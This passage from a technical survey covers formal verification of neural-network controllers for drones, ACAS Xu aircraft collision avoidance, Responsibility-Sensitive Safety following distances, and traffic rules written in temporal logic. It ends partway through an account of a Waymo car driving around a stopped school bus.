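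The example program shows how easily this happens. It includes a rule that the drone must have enough battery to return, and describes the change in charge per metre of flight as a bell curve around −0.1 with a spread of 0.2. If that spread is a standard deviation, there is a 31% chance that the change is positive, meaning that the drone gains charge as it flies. The program therefore gives the drone at least a 31% chance of getting home from any distance. Kohaut and colleagues offer the program only as an illustration, not for real flights. But the solver computes the consequences of a wrong line just as it does those of a correct one, so a reader who knows about batteries has to catch the error.

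ProMis calculates probabilities exactly, at least where they have a closed formula. If the program and its numbers are right, so is the probability at each point it computes. It interpolates between these points. Kohaut and colleagues measured the interpolation error by comparing coarse maps with a finer map from the same program. That comparison tests the sampling, but not whether a region with a probability of 0.9 is legal nine times out of ten.

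The map also gives probabilities for single points rather than for the whole route a drone flies. Suppose a route passes through 100 points, each with a 0.99 probability of being legal. If the uncertainties are independent, the chance that the whole route is legal is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If they all stem from one cause, such as fog, the chance may still be 0.99. A planner that uses the map has to determine which case applies, and it may weigh the probabilities against other goals, so the map alone does not keep a drone out of a forbidden zone.

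Kohaut and colleagues report that the computation is still too slow for scenes that change quickly, and that the probabilities are meaningful only where the map's error is known. They present computed maps but no test flights. An operator who wanted to rely on the 0.99 line in a safety argument would first have to fly along it, or simulate the flights against independent data, and count how often the drone broke a rule.

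## Aircraft collision avoidance networks checked against written properties

A drone must also avoid colliding with other aircraft. A network for this task receives distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can write rules directly about its inputs, which they could not do with pixels. Researchers have used one set of these networks as a test case for formal verification since 2017, and Ladner and colleagues still include it among the benchmarks of their 2026 competition.

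### A table of advice and 45 networks

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its planned successor is a family of systems called ACAS X. The designers of ACAS X model an encounter as a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes. A computer scores each piece of advice for each situation in advance, weighing the risk of a collision against the nuisance of needless alerts, and stores the scores in a large table. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns.

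Seven quantities determine the advice. The "ownship" is the aircraft that carries the system, and the "intruder" is the other one.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the intruder, in feet |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, as an angle from the ownship's heading |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, as an angle from the ownship's heading |
| v_own, v_int | Speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second |
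| τ | Seconds until the aircraft lose their vertical separation |
| a_prev | The previous advisory |

The system can issue five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can keep its course, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The network gives each advisory a score, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

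The table is too big for the computers on board. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the full calculation yields hundreds of gigabytes. Even a horizontal table thinned out by a factor of about 180 takes more than 2 GB, while the flight computer it cites for comparison has 512 MB. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained neural networks to reproduce the table's scores in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, and the networks did as well as the table in simulation.

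The best-known prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and outputs five scores. Together they need less than 3 MB. They are research networks, though *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes them as the most widely used reference version in the literature.

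A table has a finite number of entries, but a network also gives an answer for every situation between those entries. Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argues that no number of simulations can rule out a faulty answer between the samples.

### A property as a set of inequalities

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks should have. In words, the third is that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship, the network must not output "clear of conflict". The first part becomes a set of conditions on the inputs:

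- 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800
- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06
- ψ ≥ 3.10
- v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960

The angles are in radians, so the intruder is within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead, and its heading is almost exactly opposite (π, or 3.14, would be exact). The second part is a condition on the outputs:

score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores

As in the stop-sign proof, the solver looks for a violation, which here is an input in this range for which "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any of the other four advisories. Katz and colleagues required 42 of the 45 networks to satisfy this property. The other three networks apply when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for at least 60 seconds, so carrying on is presumably reasonable.

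### One neuron, two cases

Each neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and then applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. ReLU is the only nonlinear step. Solvers for linear inequalities are fast and well understood, but they can't handle ReLU directly. The solution is to treat positive and negative inputs to ReLU as separate cases, because ReLU is linear in each.

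In an example network with a single neuron, the input x lies between 0 and 3, the neuron computes h = max(0, x − 1), and the output is s = 5 − 2h. To prove that s is never below 1, the solver searches for an x with s < 1.

- If the neuron is inactive, x ≤ 1 and h = 0. Then s = 5, which is not below 1.
- If it is active, x ≥ 1 and h = x − 1. Then s = 7 − 2x, which is below 1 only if x is greater than 3, outside the range.

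Neither case has a solution, so the property holds. If the property had been that s is never below 2, the second case would have given a counterexample, such as x = 2.8 with s = 1.4.

With 300 neurons there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network. Their solver, Reluplex, therefore tries to avoid splitting neurons into cases. It builds on the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear inequalities, but temporarily allows a mismatch between a neuron's input and output. It then adjusts the numbers to repair the mismatch, and splits a neuron into two cases only after repairing it five times. It also tracks the range of each neuron's input. If the input must lie between 2 and 3, for example, the neuron is active and needs no split. Reluplex often had to split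 only about a tenth of the neurons to settle all the others.

Integer programming can also handle the two cases, by representing them with a variable that is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues tried this with a commercial solver, Gurobi, on eight simple test problems. Gurobi solved three within the four-hour limit, while Reluplex solved all eight.

### Ten properties and ten days of computing

The results for the ten properties were mixed:

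| Property, in brief | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score of "clear of conflict" stays under a limit | 45 | Held for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 h |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 36 | Failed for 35, held for 1 | 23 h |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held | 7.8 h |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying the same way: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held | 3.5 h |
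| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Held | 5.4 h |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 50 h |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previously weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Failed | 11 h |
| 9. Intruder near, previously weak right: strong left | 1 | Held | 28 h |
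| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 5.5 h |

Six properties held for every network they applied to. The runs that gave an answer took about ten days of computing in all.

The two failures had different causes. For property 8, the solver found an input for which the network's output differed from the table's. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it. Property 2 failed for almost every network, but the mistake was in the property, because the behaviour it ruled out turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. An engineer who knew what the system was for had to examine the counterexamples to find this mistake, which is another example of the difference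 between verification and validation.

### Solvers since 2017

These times are now out of date. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 results list thirteen tools, with α,β-CROWN in first place, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT. Marabou, the direct successor to Reluplex, is not among them.

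α,β-CROWN starts from bounds instead of cases. In the one-neuron network, h follows a bent line that starts at 0, stays there until x = 1, and then rises to 2 at x = 3. The straight line 2x/3 is never below it. So h ≤ 2x/3, and s ≥ 5 − 4x/3, which is at least 1 for every x up to 3. This one calculation proves the property without a split. In a deep network the gaps between the bent and the straight lines add up from layer to layer, and the final bound may be too loose to prove anything. The tool then adjusts the slopes of its lines to tighten the bound, and if that fails it splits a neuron and repeats the calculation for each half. Graphics processors can do much of this work in parallel.

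The size of network that solvers can handle depends on the property being checked. *Vehicle* cites solvers that verify properties of networks with up to millions of neurons. But Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, point out that tools for very large networks check only tiny fractions of the input space, typically the immediate surroundings of one example. For properties that must hold over the whole range of inputs, they considered the 270 neurons in their own work to be at the frontier in 2024. Collision avoidance needs these whole-range properties, but fortunately its networks are small.

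### Why a correct advisory does not keep aircraft apart

Each of the ten properties concerns one output at one moment. In the situation of property 3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so even from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. A strong turn that began at once would move the ownship about 22 feet sideways in that time. The usual limits for a near mid-air collision are 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If the two aircraft are at the same height, the network can therefore satisfy property 3 even though the turn comes far too late to avoid a near mid-air collision.

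The property also does not require successive advisories to be consistent. A network that alternated between "weak left" and "weak right" every second would satisfy it by never outputting "clear of conflict", yet the aircraft would fly more or less straight on. Each advisory changes where the aircraft are a second later, and so changes the next input, but a proof about the network alone leaves out this feedback.

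In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) also considered the ten properties insufficient for certification, but for different reasons. They argued that proving local properties of a network does not cover what certification demands, and they saw no explicit link between the ten properties and the industry standard for ACAS Xu.

### A proved envelope as the specification

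Teuber and colleagues bring in the loop with differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that combine decisions by a computer with continuous motion. A model in this language is a small program whose steps include differential equations as well as assignments and choices. Its central kind of statement has the form

start → [(control; motion)*] safe

The star means that control and motion alternate any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula therefore means that a system that begins in an allowed state is safe after any number of rounds, without a time limit.

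The "control" part can be a single controller or a control envelope, a rule that gives all the actions a controller may choose in each situation. Teuber and colleagues illustrate this with a car approaching a slower one. In a simplified version with round numbers, the car closes the gap at 10 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s², and makes a new decision every second. It needs 10 metres to lose the extra speed. The envelope always allows full braking. It allows the car to hold its speed only if more than 10 metres will remain a second later, so the gap must now exceed 20 metres. The envelope therefore allows both actions at 25 metres but only braking at 15 metres.

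The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every allowed action. Here, the invariant is that the gap exceeds the braking distance, so this remains true after any number of decisions.

The envelope allows more than one action, so a network can learn to choose among them for other goals, such as a comfortable ride or few alerts. VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, requires the network to output an allowed action whenever the invariant holds, which is a property of the network alone. They prove that if a solver confirms this property, the envelope's safety theorem also applies to the system containing the network. Daggitt and colleagues divided the proof for their crosswind car in much the same way, but they modeled time in discrete steps, whereas the logic used here also covers what happens between decisions.

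Braking distance grows with the square of speed, but the usual solvers accept only linear conditions. A second algorithm, Mosaic, replaces the curved boundaries with straight pieces, then checks exactly whether any counterexample it finds is real or comes from the approximation. It also sorts the conditions so that the solver does not examine the same inputs repeatedly. For the aircraft networks, plain rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion separate questions for the solver, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

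Their main test was a vertical collision avoidance system, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. It too is a research prototype, and its networks have six hidden layers of 45 neurons each. They took the envelope from a published proof about ACAS X. For intruders in level flight, they analysed eight networks, one for each previous advisory other than "clear of conflict".

Two of the eight networks, those for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend", passed in less than half an hour each. The other six failed. For each of these, the tool listed every region of inputs in which the network leaves the envelope, rather than stopping at the first counterexample. This took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network and produced between about 5,300 and 49,000 regions. In one example, the network advises the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then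 to reverse and descend at that rate. Six seconds later the aircraft have an avoidable near mid-air collision.

The number of regions depends partly on how the network's linear pieces divide up the inputs, so it does not measure how often pilots would meet such a situation. Engineers can still use the regions to decide where to retrain the network or install a fallback. In another experiment, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in gusts of wind. It performed very well on average, and only the verification revealed that unlikely gusts could make it fail in large parts of the input range.

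The finding that two networks are "safe for unlimited time" is limited in two ways. The analysis ignores "clear of conflict" outputs, as the earlier ACAS X proof did, and it assumes that the intruder neither climbs nor descends. When Teuber and colleagues dropped the assumption about the intruder, a partial search found counterexamples even for these two networks.

### Keeping the table as a safety net

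Damour and colleagues chose a different specification, the table itself. Their system uses the network wherever they can prove that it agrees with the table, and elsewhere uses the original table entries, which they store in a "safety net". To build it, they divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring table entries. For each box, a solver works out which advisories the network can output inside it and checks that the table gives each of them at some corner. The boxes that fail go into the safety net. In flight, a small module checks whether the current situation falls in a stored box. If it does, the aircraft follows the table, and otherwise the network.

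This runtime monitor is unusual. The engineers have worked out in advance where the network fails, so the monitor needs no independent sensor and does not check the network's output.

The checking had two stages. The first used DeepPoly, a fast tool that overestimates the set of possible outputs. Its proofs that a property holds are reliable, but its results are often inconclusive. It took about a quarter of an hour for each of the three network designs. Reluplex and another exact solver then took 48 to 63 hours to check the remaining boxes of the input space. The proof covers only aircraft at the same height and with one fixed pair of speeds, 438 and 414 feet per second, which Damour and colleagues argue are the worst case most of the time. This restricted case has 304,000 boxes, compared with about 37 billion for the full input space.

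In 87% of the boxes, all corners have the same advisory and the network must match it. In the rest, it may give any advisory found at a corner. If one corner has "weak left" and another "weak right", either one passes.

The larger assumption is that the table is right. Teuber and colleagues mention that the research that supplied their envelope found an original proposal for ACAS X unsafe. A network that agrees perfectly with a flawed table reproduces its flaws. Damour and colleagues therefore rely on the aviation authorities' acceptance of the table as part of a standard. In their assurance case, which has about 120 elements, they explicitly question whether agreement with the table is enough, and they respond by comparing the new system with the old one in simulated encounters. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, a follow-up, develops reusable argument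 patterns from this work for an aviation standard still in preparation.

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, published the first open-source safety nets in August 2026. They used simplified horizontal and vertical systems and tested the networks at every grid point of the table, without a solver. The networks matched the table at 99.65% of the points in the horizontal system and 97.77% in the vertical one, and the safety nets store the table's outputs for the rest. A less accurate network needs a larger safety net, but the combined system still agrees with the table at every grid point. They argue that this meets several of the European regulator's objectives for machine learning by construction.

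The guarantee holds only at the grid points. In flight, the system rounds each situation to the nearest grid point, whereas the original table interpolates. The horizontal grid has 41 values for the full circle of directions, or one every 9 degrees if they are evenly spaced. An intruder 5,000 feet away can then be almost 400 feet to one side of the point for which the advisory is correct. The boxes that Damour and colleagues used have no such gaps.

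These particular safety nets also probably don't save any memory. Christensen and colleagues compare their sizes, 4.8 MiB for the horizontal system and 223 MiB for the vertical one, with the 4 GiB of the full ACAS Xu table, but the simplified systems have far smaller tables. The horizontal table has 40 parts with 53,792 points each, about 2.2 million in all, so a plain list with one byte per point for the best advisory would need about 2 MiB. The vertical table has about 36 million points and would need about 35 MiB. Christensen and colleagues estimate that tighter storage would reduce their vertical safety net to about 20 MiB, and they present the work as a demonstration of method, not a size estimate for the real system. Still, the case for a network depends on its being smaller than an ordinary compressed table. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* describes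 one way to compress the tables, using charts of yes-or-no questions in which identical branches are merged.

### The embedding gap

The ten properties are stated in feet and radians, but networks usually learn better from small numbers of similar size, so engineers rescale the inputs. The threshold of 55,947.691 feet in property 1 is probably a round number on the network's scale, converted back into feet.

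The crosswind car in *Vehicle* shows what this does to a rule. Its sensor readings lie between −4 and 4 metres, and the network receives (reading + 4) / 8, a number between 0 and 1. The limits of −3.25 and 3.25 metres become 0.09375 and 0.90625. The rule itself changes too. In metres it was

|correction + 2 × (current reading) − (previous reading)| < 1.25

If a and b are the rescaled readings, current and previous, the same rule is

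|correction + 16a − 8b − 4| < 1.25

Few experts on cars would recognise this, and an engineer can easily make a mistake when converting it by hand. If she rescales the limits but leaves the formula unchanged, the solver will prove or refute a rule about a different car, and its output won't show the mistake.

*Vehicle* divides the argument into three statements. First, the car stays on the road with any controller that obeys the rule in metres. Second, any network that obeys the rescaled rule also obeys the rule in metres, once the rescaling is included. Third, this particular network obeys the rescaled rule. Theorem provers are good at proving the first and network solvers the third, but neither is suited to the second, a problem called the embedding gap. *Vehicle* bridges this gap by generating every version of the rule from a single text in metres, which a road expert can check. Teuber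 and colleagues object that the tool accepted only linear properties, which excludes rules like the one about braking distance.

### Sensors, rounding and faulty solvers

Property 3 is about the distance that the network receives, which may differ from the true distance. If the sensor can be wrong by 100 feet, an intruder at 1,750 feet may appear at 1,850, outside the range of the proof. To cover true distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, engineers would have to prove the property for readings from 1,400 to 1,900. This is often feasible, and the crosswind car's proof includes such an allowance. But engineers need to know the largest possible error, which has to come from tests of the sensor.

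Rounding affects the solver as well as the network. Exact fractions would have made Reluplex at least ten times slower, so it used floating-point arithmetic. Every 5,000 steps it measured the accumulated error, and it restored the original equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues say this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee them. α,β-CROWN also uses floating-point arithmetic.

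A verifier is a complicated program and may contain bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but nobody knows the right answers beforehand, so a verifier that wrongly claims to have proved a property loses points only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample. ACT, one of the 2026 entrants, looks for bugs in verifiers by running the network on sample inputs and checking that the results lie within the calculated bounds.

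As a more thorough remedy, Katz and colleagues suggest future work in which the solver could write out a proof for a separate program to check. For a linear contradiction, such a proof can be very short. In the active case of the one-neuron example, the proof that 7 − 2x < 1 and x ≤ 3 cannot both be true would be to double the second inequality and add it to the first, which gives 7 < 7. The checker only has to multiply, add and compare, so it can use exact fractions and be short enough for people to inspect. The full proof needs an entry like this for every case, and property 1 alone took about 1.5 million splits.

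Even a checked proof would describe a network that calculates exactly, while the one on the aircraft rounds. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly stronger property than they need, such as that "clear of conflict" scores at least 0.01 worse than the best advisory, and showing separately that rounding on the aircraft's chip shifts no score by as much as 0.005. Christensen and colleagues' grid check has an advantage here because it runs the actual software. At the speeds they measured on a desktop processor, checking all 39 million points of both systems would take about half an hour. Engineers could therefore repeat the check on the aircraft's own hardware, which would take longer but include that hardware's rounding.

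## Safe-distance formulas and traffic law for automated driving

The control envelope for a car closing in on a slower one reduced to a braking-distance calculation. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a well-known safety model for automated driving, starts from the same calculation. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) present the model in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology.

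"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" calls for a proof of safety because it holds that test driving cannot provide enough evidence. It puts the rate for human drivers at one fatal accident per million hours and argues that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer, or one per billion hours. At 30 miles per hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles. Even a test that long would provide little evidence, because a car that causes an average of one fatal accident per billion hours has about a 37% chance of finishing it without any. Engineers would also have to repeat the test if they then changed the planning software.

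The model does not promise that a car will never be in an accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if its neighbours swerve into it, and it could avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. RSS promises that the car will never cause an accident. To define "cause", Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn to the duty of care in tort law, the duty to take reasonable care not to harm others, and reduce it to five principles:

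- Do not hit another car from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on right of way when others fail to give it.
- Take care where the view is limited.
- Avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

### The minimum following distance

When one car follows another in a single lane, RSS counts the gap as safe if the follower would avoid a collision in a particular worst case. In that case, the leader brakes as hard as the model allows. The follower accelerates as hard as the model allows during its response time, then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate until it stops.

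The gap shrinks only while the follower is the faster car. Since the model has the follower braking more gently than the leader, a follower that is faster remains so until it stops. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars are standing. To leave room at the end, the follower needs its reaction distance, plus its own stopping distance, minus the leader's stopping distance:

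d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's acceleration during that time. The rear car must brake at b_min or harder, and the front car is assumed to brake at no more than b_max. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Take two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), a response time of 1 second, an acceleration of 2 m/s² during it, and a leader that brakes at up to 8 m/s²:

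| Distance in metres | Follower brakes at 4 m/s² or more | Follower brakes at 6 m/s² or more |
|---|---|---|
| Follower, during the response time | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| Follower, braking from 32 m/s | 128.0 | 85.3 |
| Leader, braking from 30 m/s | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| Minimum gap | 102.8 | 60.1 |

Changing one assumption about the follower's own brakes thus changes the answer by more than 40 metres.

For two cars driving towards each other in one lane, RSS adds the reaction and stopping distances of both and requires the wrong-way car to brake harder. If both drive at 15 m/s, with the same response time and acceleration as before, and the wrong-way car must brake at 6 m/s² but the other at only 3 m/s², the minimum gap is about 104 metres. The difference in required braking reflects a judgement about responsibility, not a law of physics, and a court or regulator could reasonably choose other numbers.

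### A monitor around a learned planner

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the model, describes each RSS rule as a safety condition paired with a proper response. The condition, such as a minimum gap to the car ahead, is one that a computer can check instantly. The proper response is a control strategy that keeps the car safe if the condition held when the response began. The computer can therefore check one inequality now instead of working out everything the car ahead might do in the next minute.

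The car may drive freely while the gap is large enough. For one response time after the gap falls below the minimum, the car may still accelerate at up to *a*. It must then brake at *b_min* or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the gap is still unsafe, it must not set off.

A runtime monitor can apply this rule to any planner, including a neural network. It uses the speeds and the gap to compute the highest acceleration that the proper response permits, and lowers the planner's command if it exceeds that limit. When several cars are nearby, the monitor computes a limit for each one and applies the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions so that the monitor could handle each car separately. If a leader also had to speed up whenever somebody approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for one car and brake for another, and the monitor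 would have to consider all the cars together.

The proof that such a car never hits the one in front is by induction over time, like the proof for the car in a crosswind. The car sets off with a safe gap, and a collision can happen only after the gap becomes unsafe. When the gap becomes unsafe, the car begins the proper response, with just enough room for the worst case. The response ends with either a safe gap or a stationary car, which may not set off until the gap is safe. In both cases the argument starts again from a safe state. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a proof for driving in one direction, machine-checked in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic, the logic in which Teuber and colleagues write their envelopes. It also derives monitors that check whether the cars in a simulator move as the formal model assumes.

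The single-lane proof has four main assumptions:

- The leader never brakes harder than b_max and never drives backwards.
- The follower brakes at b_min or harder after no more than the response time.
- The speeds and the gap that the monitor receives are correct.
- No other car moves into the gap.

If the leader in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 45 metres. A follower that kept a gap of 103 metres and did no more than the model requires would hit it at about 9.5 m/s (34 km/h), but would not be at fault under the model.

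RSS also treats lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden areas this way. To support the assumption about measurements, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on redundancy, with at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any object. If each of two subsystems misses an object once in 30,000 times, and the misses are independent, both miss it about once in a billion times. But heavy snow could blind a camera and a laser scanner together, and then the two rates can no longer be multiplied.

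### Friction, slopes and unknown brakes

The monitor also needs values for both cars' brakes and for the road. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), Koopman, Osyk and Weast object that these values vary widely and are often unavailable to the car. They conclude that guaranteeing safety under such conditions makes it hard to preserve permissiveness, which is how freely a system can operate without breaking its safety constraints. Mobileye was already using RSS in its fully automated test cars when they wrote.

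On a level road, no car can brake harder than about μ × 9.81 m/s², where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road. Suppose μ is 0.3 on a snowy road, which limits braking to 2.9 m/s². If both cars in the example are on snow, the minimum gap is only 52 metres, because the leader cannot stop quickly either. But if the leader has reached a cleared stretch, where it can brake at 8 m/s², the follower needs 149 metres. A follower that cannot detect which case applies has to keep 149 metres or slow down. If it still uses the dry-road figure of 4 m/s² for its own brakes, it will calculate a safe gap of 103 metres, which is too short when the leader is on the cleared stretch.

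Slopes have a smaller effect. A 5% downhill gradient reduces both cars' braking by about 0.5 m/s², which increases the gap from 103 metres to about 117.

Koopman and colleagues divide the operating domain into small subdivisions, which they call μODDs, rather than feeding probability distributions into the formula. The remaining uncertainty is whether the chosen subdivision covers the road the car is on. This suits an assurance case because the formula and its proof stay the same for every subdivision, and engineers can gather separate evidence that the car recognises, for example, when it is driving on wet asphalt.

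Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They note that a car that allows for unlimited braking by the car ahead must treat that car as if it were standing still. In the example that would require 159 metres, too much for normal traffic. They want regulators to set reasonable values, with different ones for wet roads, ice and snow. The industry standard IEEE 2846-2022 specifies which kinds of assumption about other road users' foreseeable behaviour a safety model must include, such as a limit on how hard the car ahead will brake, but it does not fix the values for a particular road. Agreed values would help to decide who was to blame for a crash, but the car would still need another way to determine how slippery the road is.

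Another weakness of RSS is that a car can satisfy a rule against collisions by stopping in a live traffic lane. Hasuo and colleagues therefore developed goal-aware RSS, which *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) summarises. Its central statement has the form

[P] α [Q] : S

This means that if P is true when the manoeuvre α begins, then α ends, Q is true when it ends, and S is true throughout. In the case study, a car has to pull over. S is the absence of collisions, Q is that the car has stopped at the desired place, and P is the condition on the surrounding traffic that makes this possible. Each driving scenario needs its own rule, which engineers can derive by following fixed steps in the logic instead of reasoning informally on paper. But P still depends on what the brakes can do, so the problem of the snowy road remains.

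### A traffic law in temporal logic

Beyond the five principles, an automated car has to follow rules on solid lines, priority signs and overtaking, which legislators wrote for human readers. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) reviewed earlier attempts to put such rules into logic and found no comprehensive formal set. According to *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021), one group formalised three overtaking rules from the German code and checked them with a theorem prover, and another assessed overtaking against the code of Queensland, Australia. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of the field, lists two papers in which Maierhofer and colleagues put motorway rules and, later, junction rules into temporal logic.

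The German rule on following distance is a good example of the work involved. It requires drivers, as a rule, to keep a gap large enough to stop behind the vehicle in front even if that vehicle brakes suddenly. In a simplified formula of the kind Maierhofer and colleagues use, with "ego" for the automated car, this might become:

always ((in_front(other, ego) ∧ same_lane(other, ego) ∧ ¬ within the last 3 s: cut_in(other, ego)) ⇒ safe_gap(ego, other))

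The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Several phrases in the law forced a choice:

| Phrase in the law | What the engineer has to decide |
|---|---|
| as a rule | Which exceptions exist. Here, a car that has just cut in does not count for 3 seconds. |
| the vehicle in front | Whether a car with one wheel across the lane marking is in the same lane. |
| brakes suddenly | How hard the leader may brake, which is b_max in RSS. |
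| large enough to stop | How quickly the ego car responds and how hard it can brake. |

The law does not specify any of these numbers. The predicate *safe_gap* can contain the RSS formula, and one of the works in the 2020 review expresses that formula in temporal logic.

Without the exception for cutting in, a careful driver would break the rule when another car pulled in too close. Suppose a car pulls in 40 metres ahead while both cars drive at 30 m/s. If the ego car brakes gently, at 2 m/s² for three seconds, the gap grows to 49 metres and its own speed drops to 24 m/s. At that speed, if it can brake at 6 m/s², the formula requires only 25 metres, so three seconds are more than enough to restore the safe distance. However, the traffic rule does not require the car to brake during those seconds, so a planner that followed only this rule could keep its speed and remain too close. The RSS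 proper response would require braking after one second.

Signal temporal logic, a variant for measured quantities, gives a number instead of "true" or "false". For the following distance, the number can be the actual gap minus the minimum. Under the stricter assumption about the follower's brakes, a gap of 110 metres scores about +7 and a gap of 90 metres about −13. A planner can use this score to choose the path with the largest margin, and a training programme can use it as a soft constraint.

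Engineers can also test a formal rule on recordings of human traffic. One set of rules for dual carriageways was tested this way on a public dataset. Engineers can use such a test to check the rule as well as the drivers. Driving instructors commonly recommend a gap of two seconds, which is 60 metres at 30 m/s. A driver who follows that advice is a few centimetres short of the laxer of the two RSS distances and 43 metres short of the stricter one. A formal rule with the stricter numbers would therefore classify many careful motorway drivers as breaking the law. The engineer then has to decide whether the law requires a larger gap than people keep or the numbers are wrong.

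### Conflicts, repairs and translations

The rules in a highway code can conflict. If a van breaks down in a lane with a solid line beside it, a car behind it must either cross the line or block the road, and both break a rule. The work on the Queensland code resolves such conflicts by ranking the rules by priority. A planner can then choose the path that breaks only the least important ones, an approach known as least-violating control.

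A planner can also repair a path before the car breaks a rule. Suppose a car at 30 m/s plans to overtake a lorry at 22 m/s and return to the right-hand lane after five seconds, when it will be only 15 metres ahead. A monitor checks the plan against the rule on cutting in and finds a violation at the fifth second. The planner keeps the first five seconds of the plan and delays the return by two more, which adds 16 metres to the gap. The repaired path obeys the law only if the other vehicles move roughly as the software predicted. If the lorry speeds up to 26 m/s during those two seconds, the car gains only 8 metres. The 2025 survey cites recent work on such planners, including one guided by digitised traffic rules and one that uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to comply with rules in advance.

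Writing formulas for a whole highway code is slow, and every country has its own. The survey also lists TR2MTL (2024), a framework in which a large language model translates traffic rules into metric temporal logic, a temporal logic with time limits. Like the drone rules that DeepSeek wrote, such a formula can have correct syntax and the wrong meaning. Take a law under which a driver must stop for a school bus with flashing lights and stay there until the lights go off. Let *lights_on* be true while the car is near such a bus and the lights are flashing, let *lights_start* mark the moment when this begins, and allow the car 3 seconds to stop. Two possible translations are:

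- always (lights_start ⇒ within 3 s: standing)
- always ((throughout the last 3 s: lights_on) ⇒ standing)

If a car stops after three seconds, waits one more second and then drives past the children while the lights are still flashing, it satisfies the first formula but violates the second.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

In the autumn of 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo did something very similar. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident, which happened on 22 September. A Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued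 down the road past the other side of the bus.

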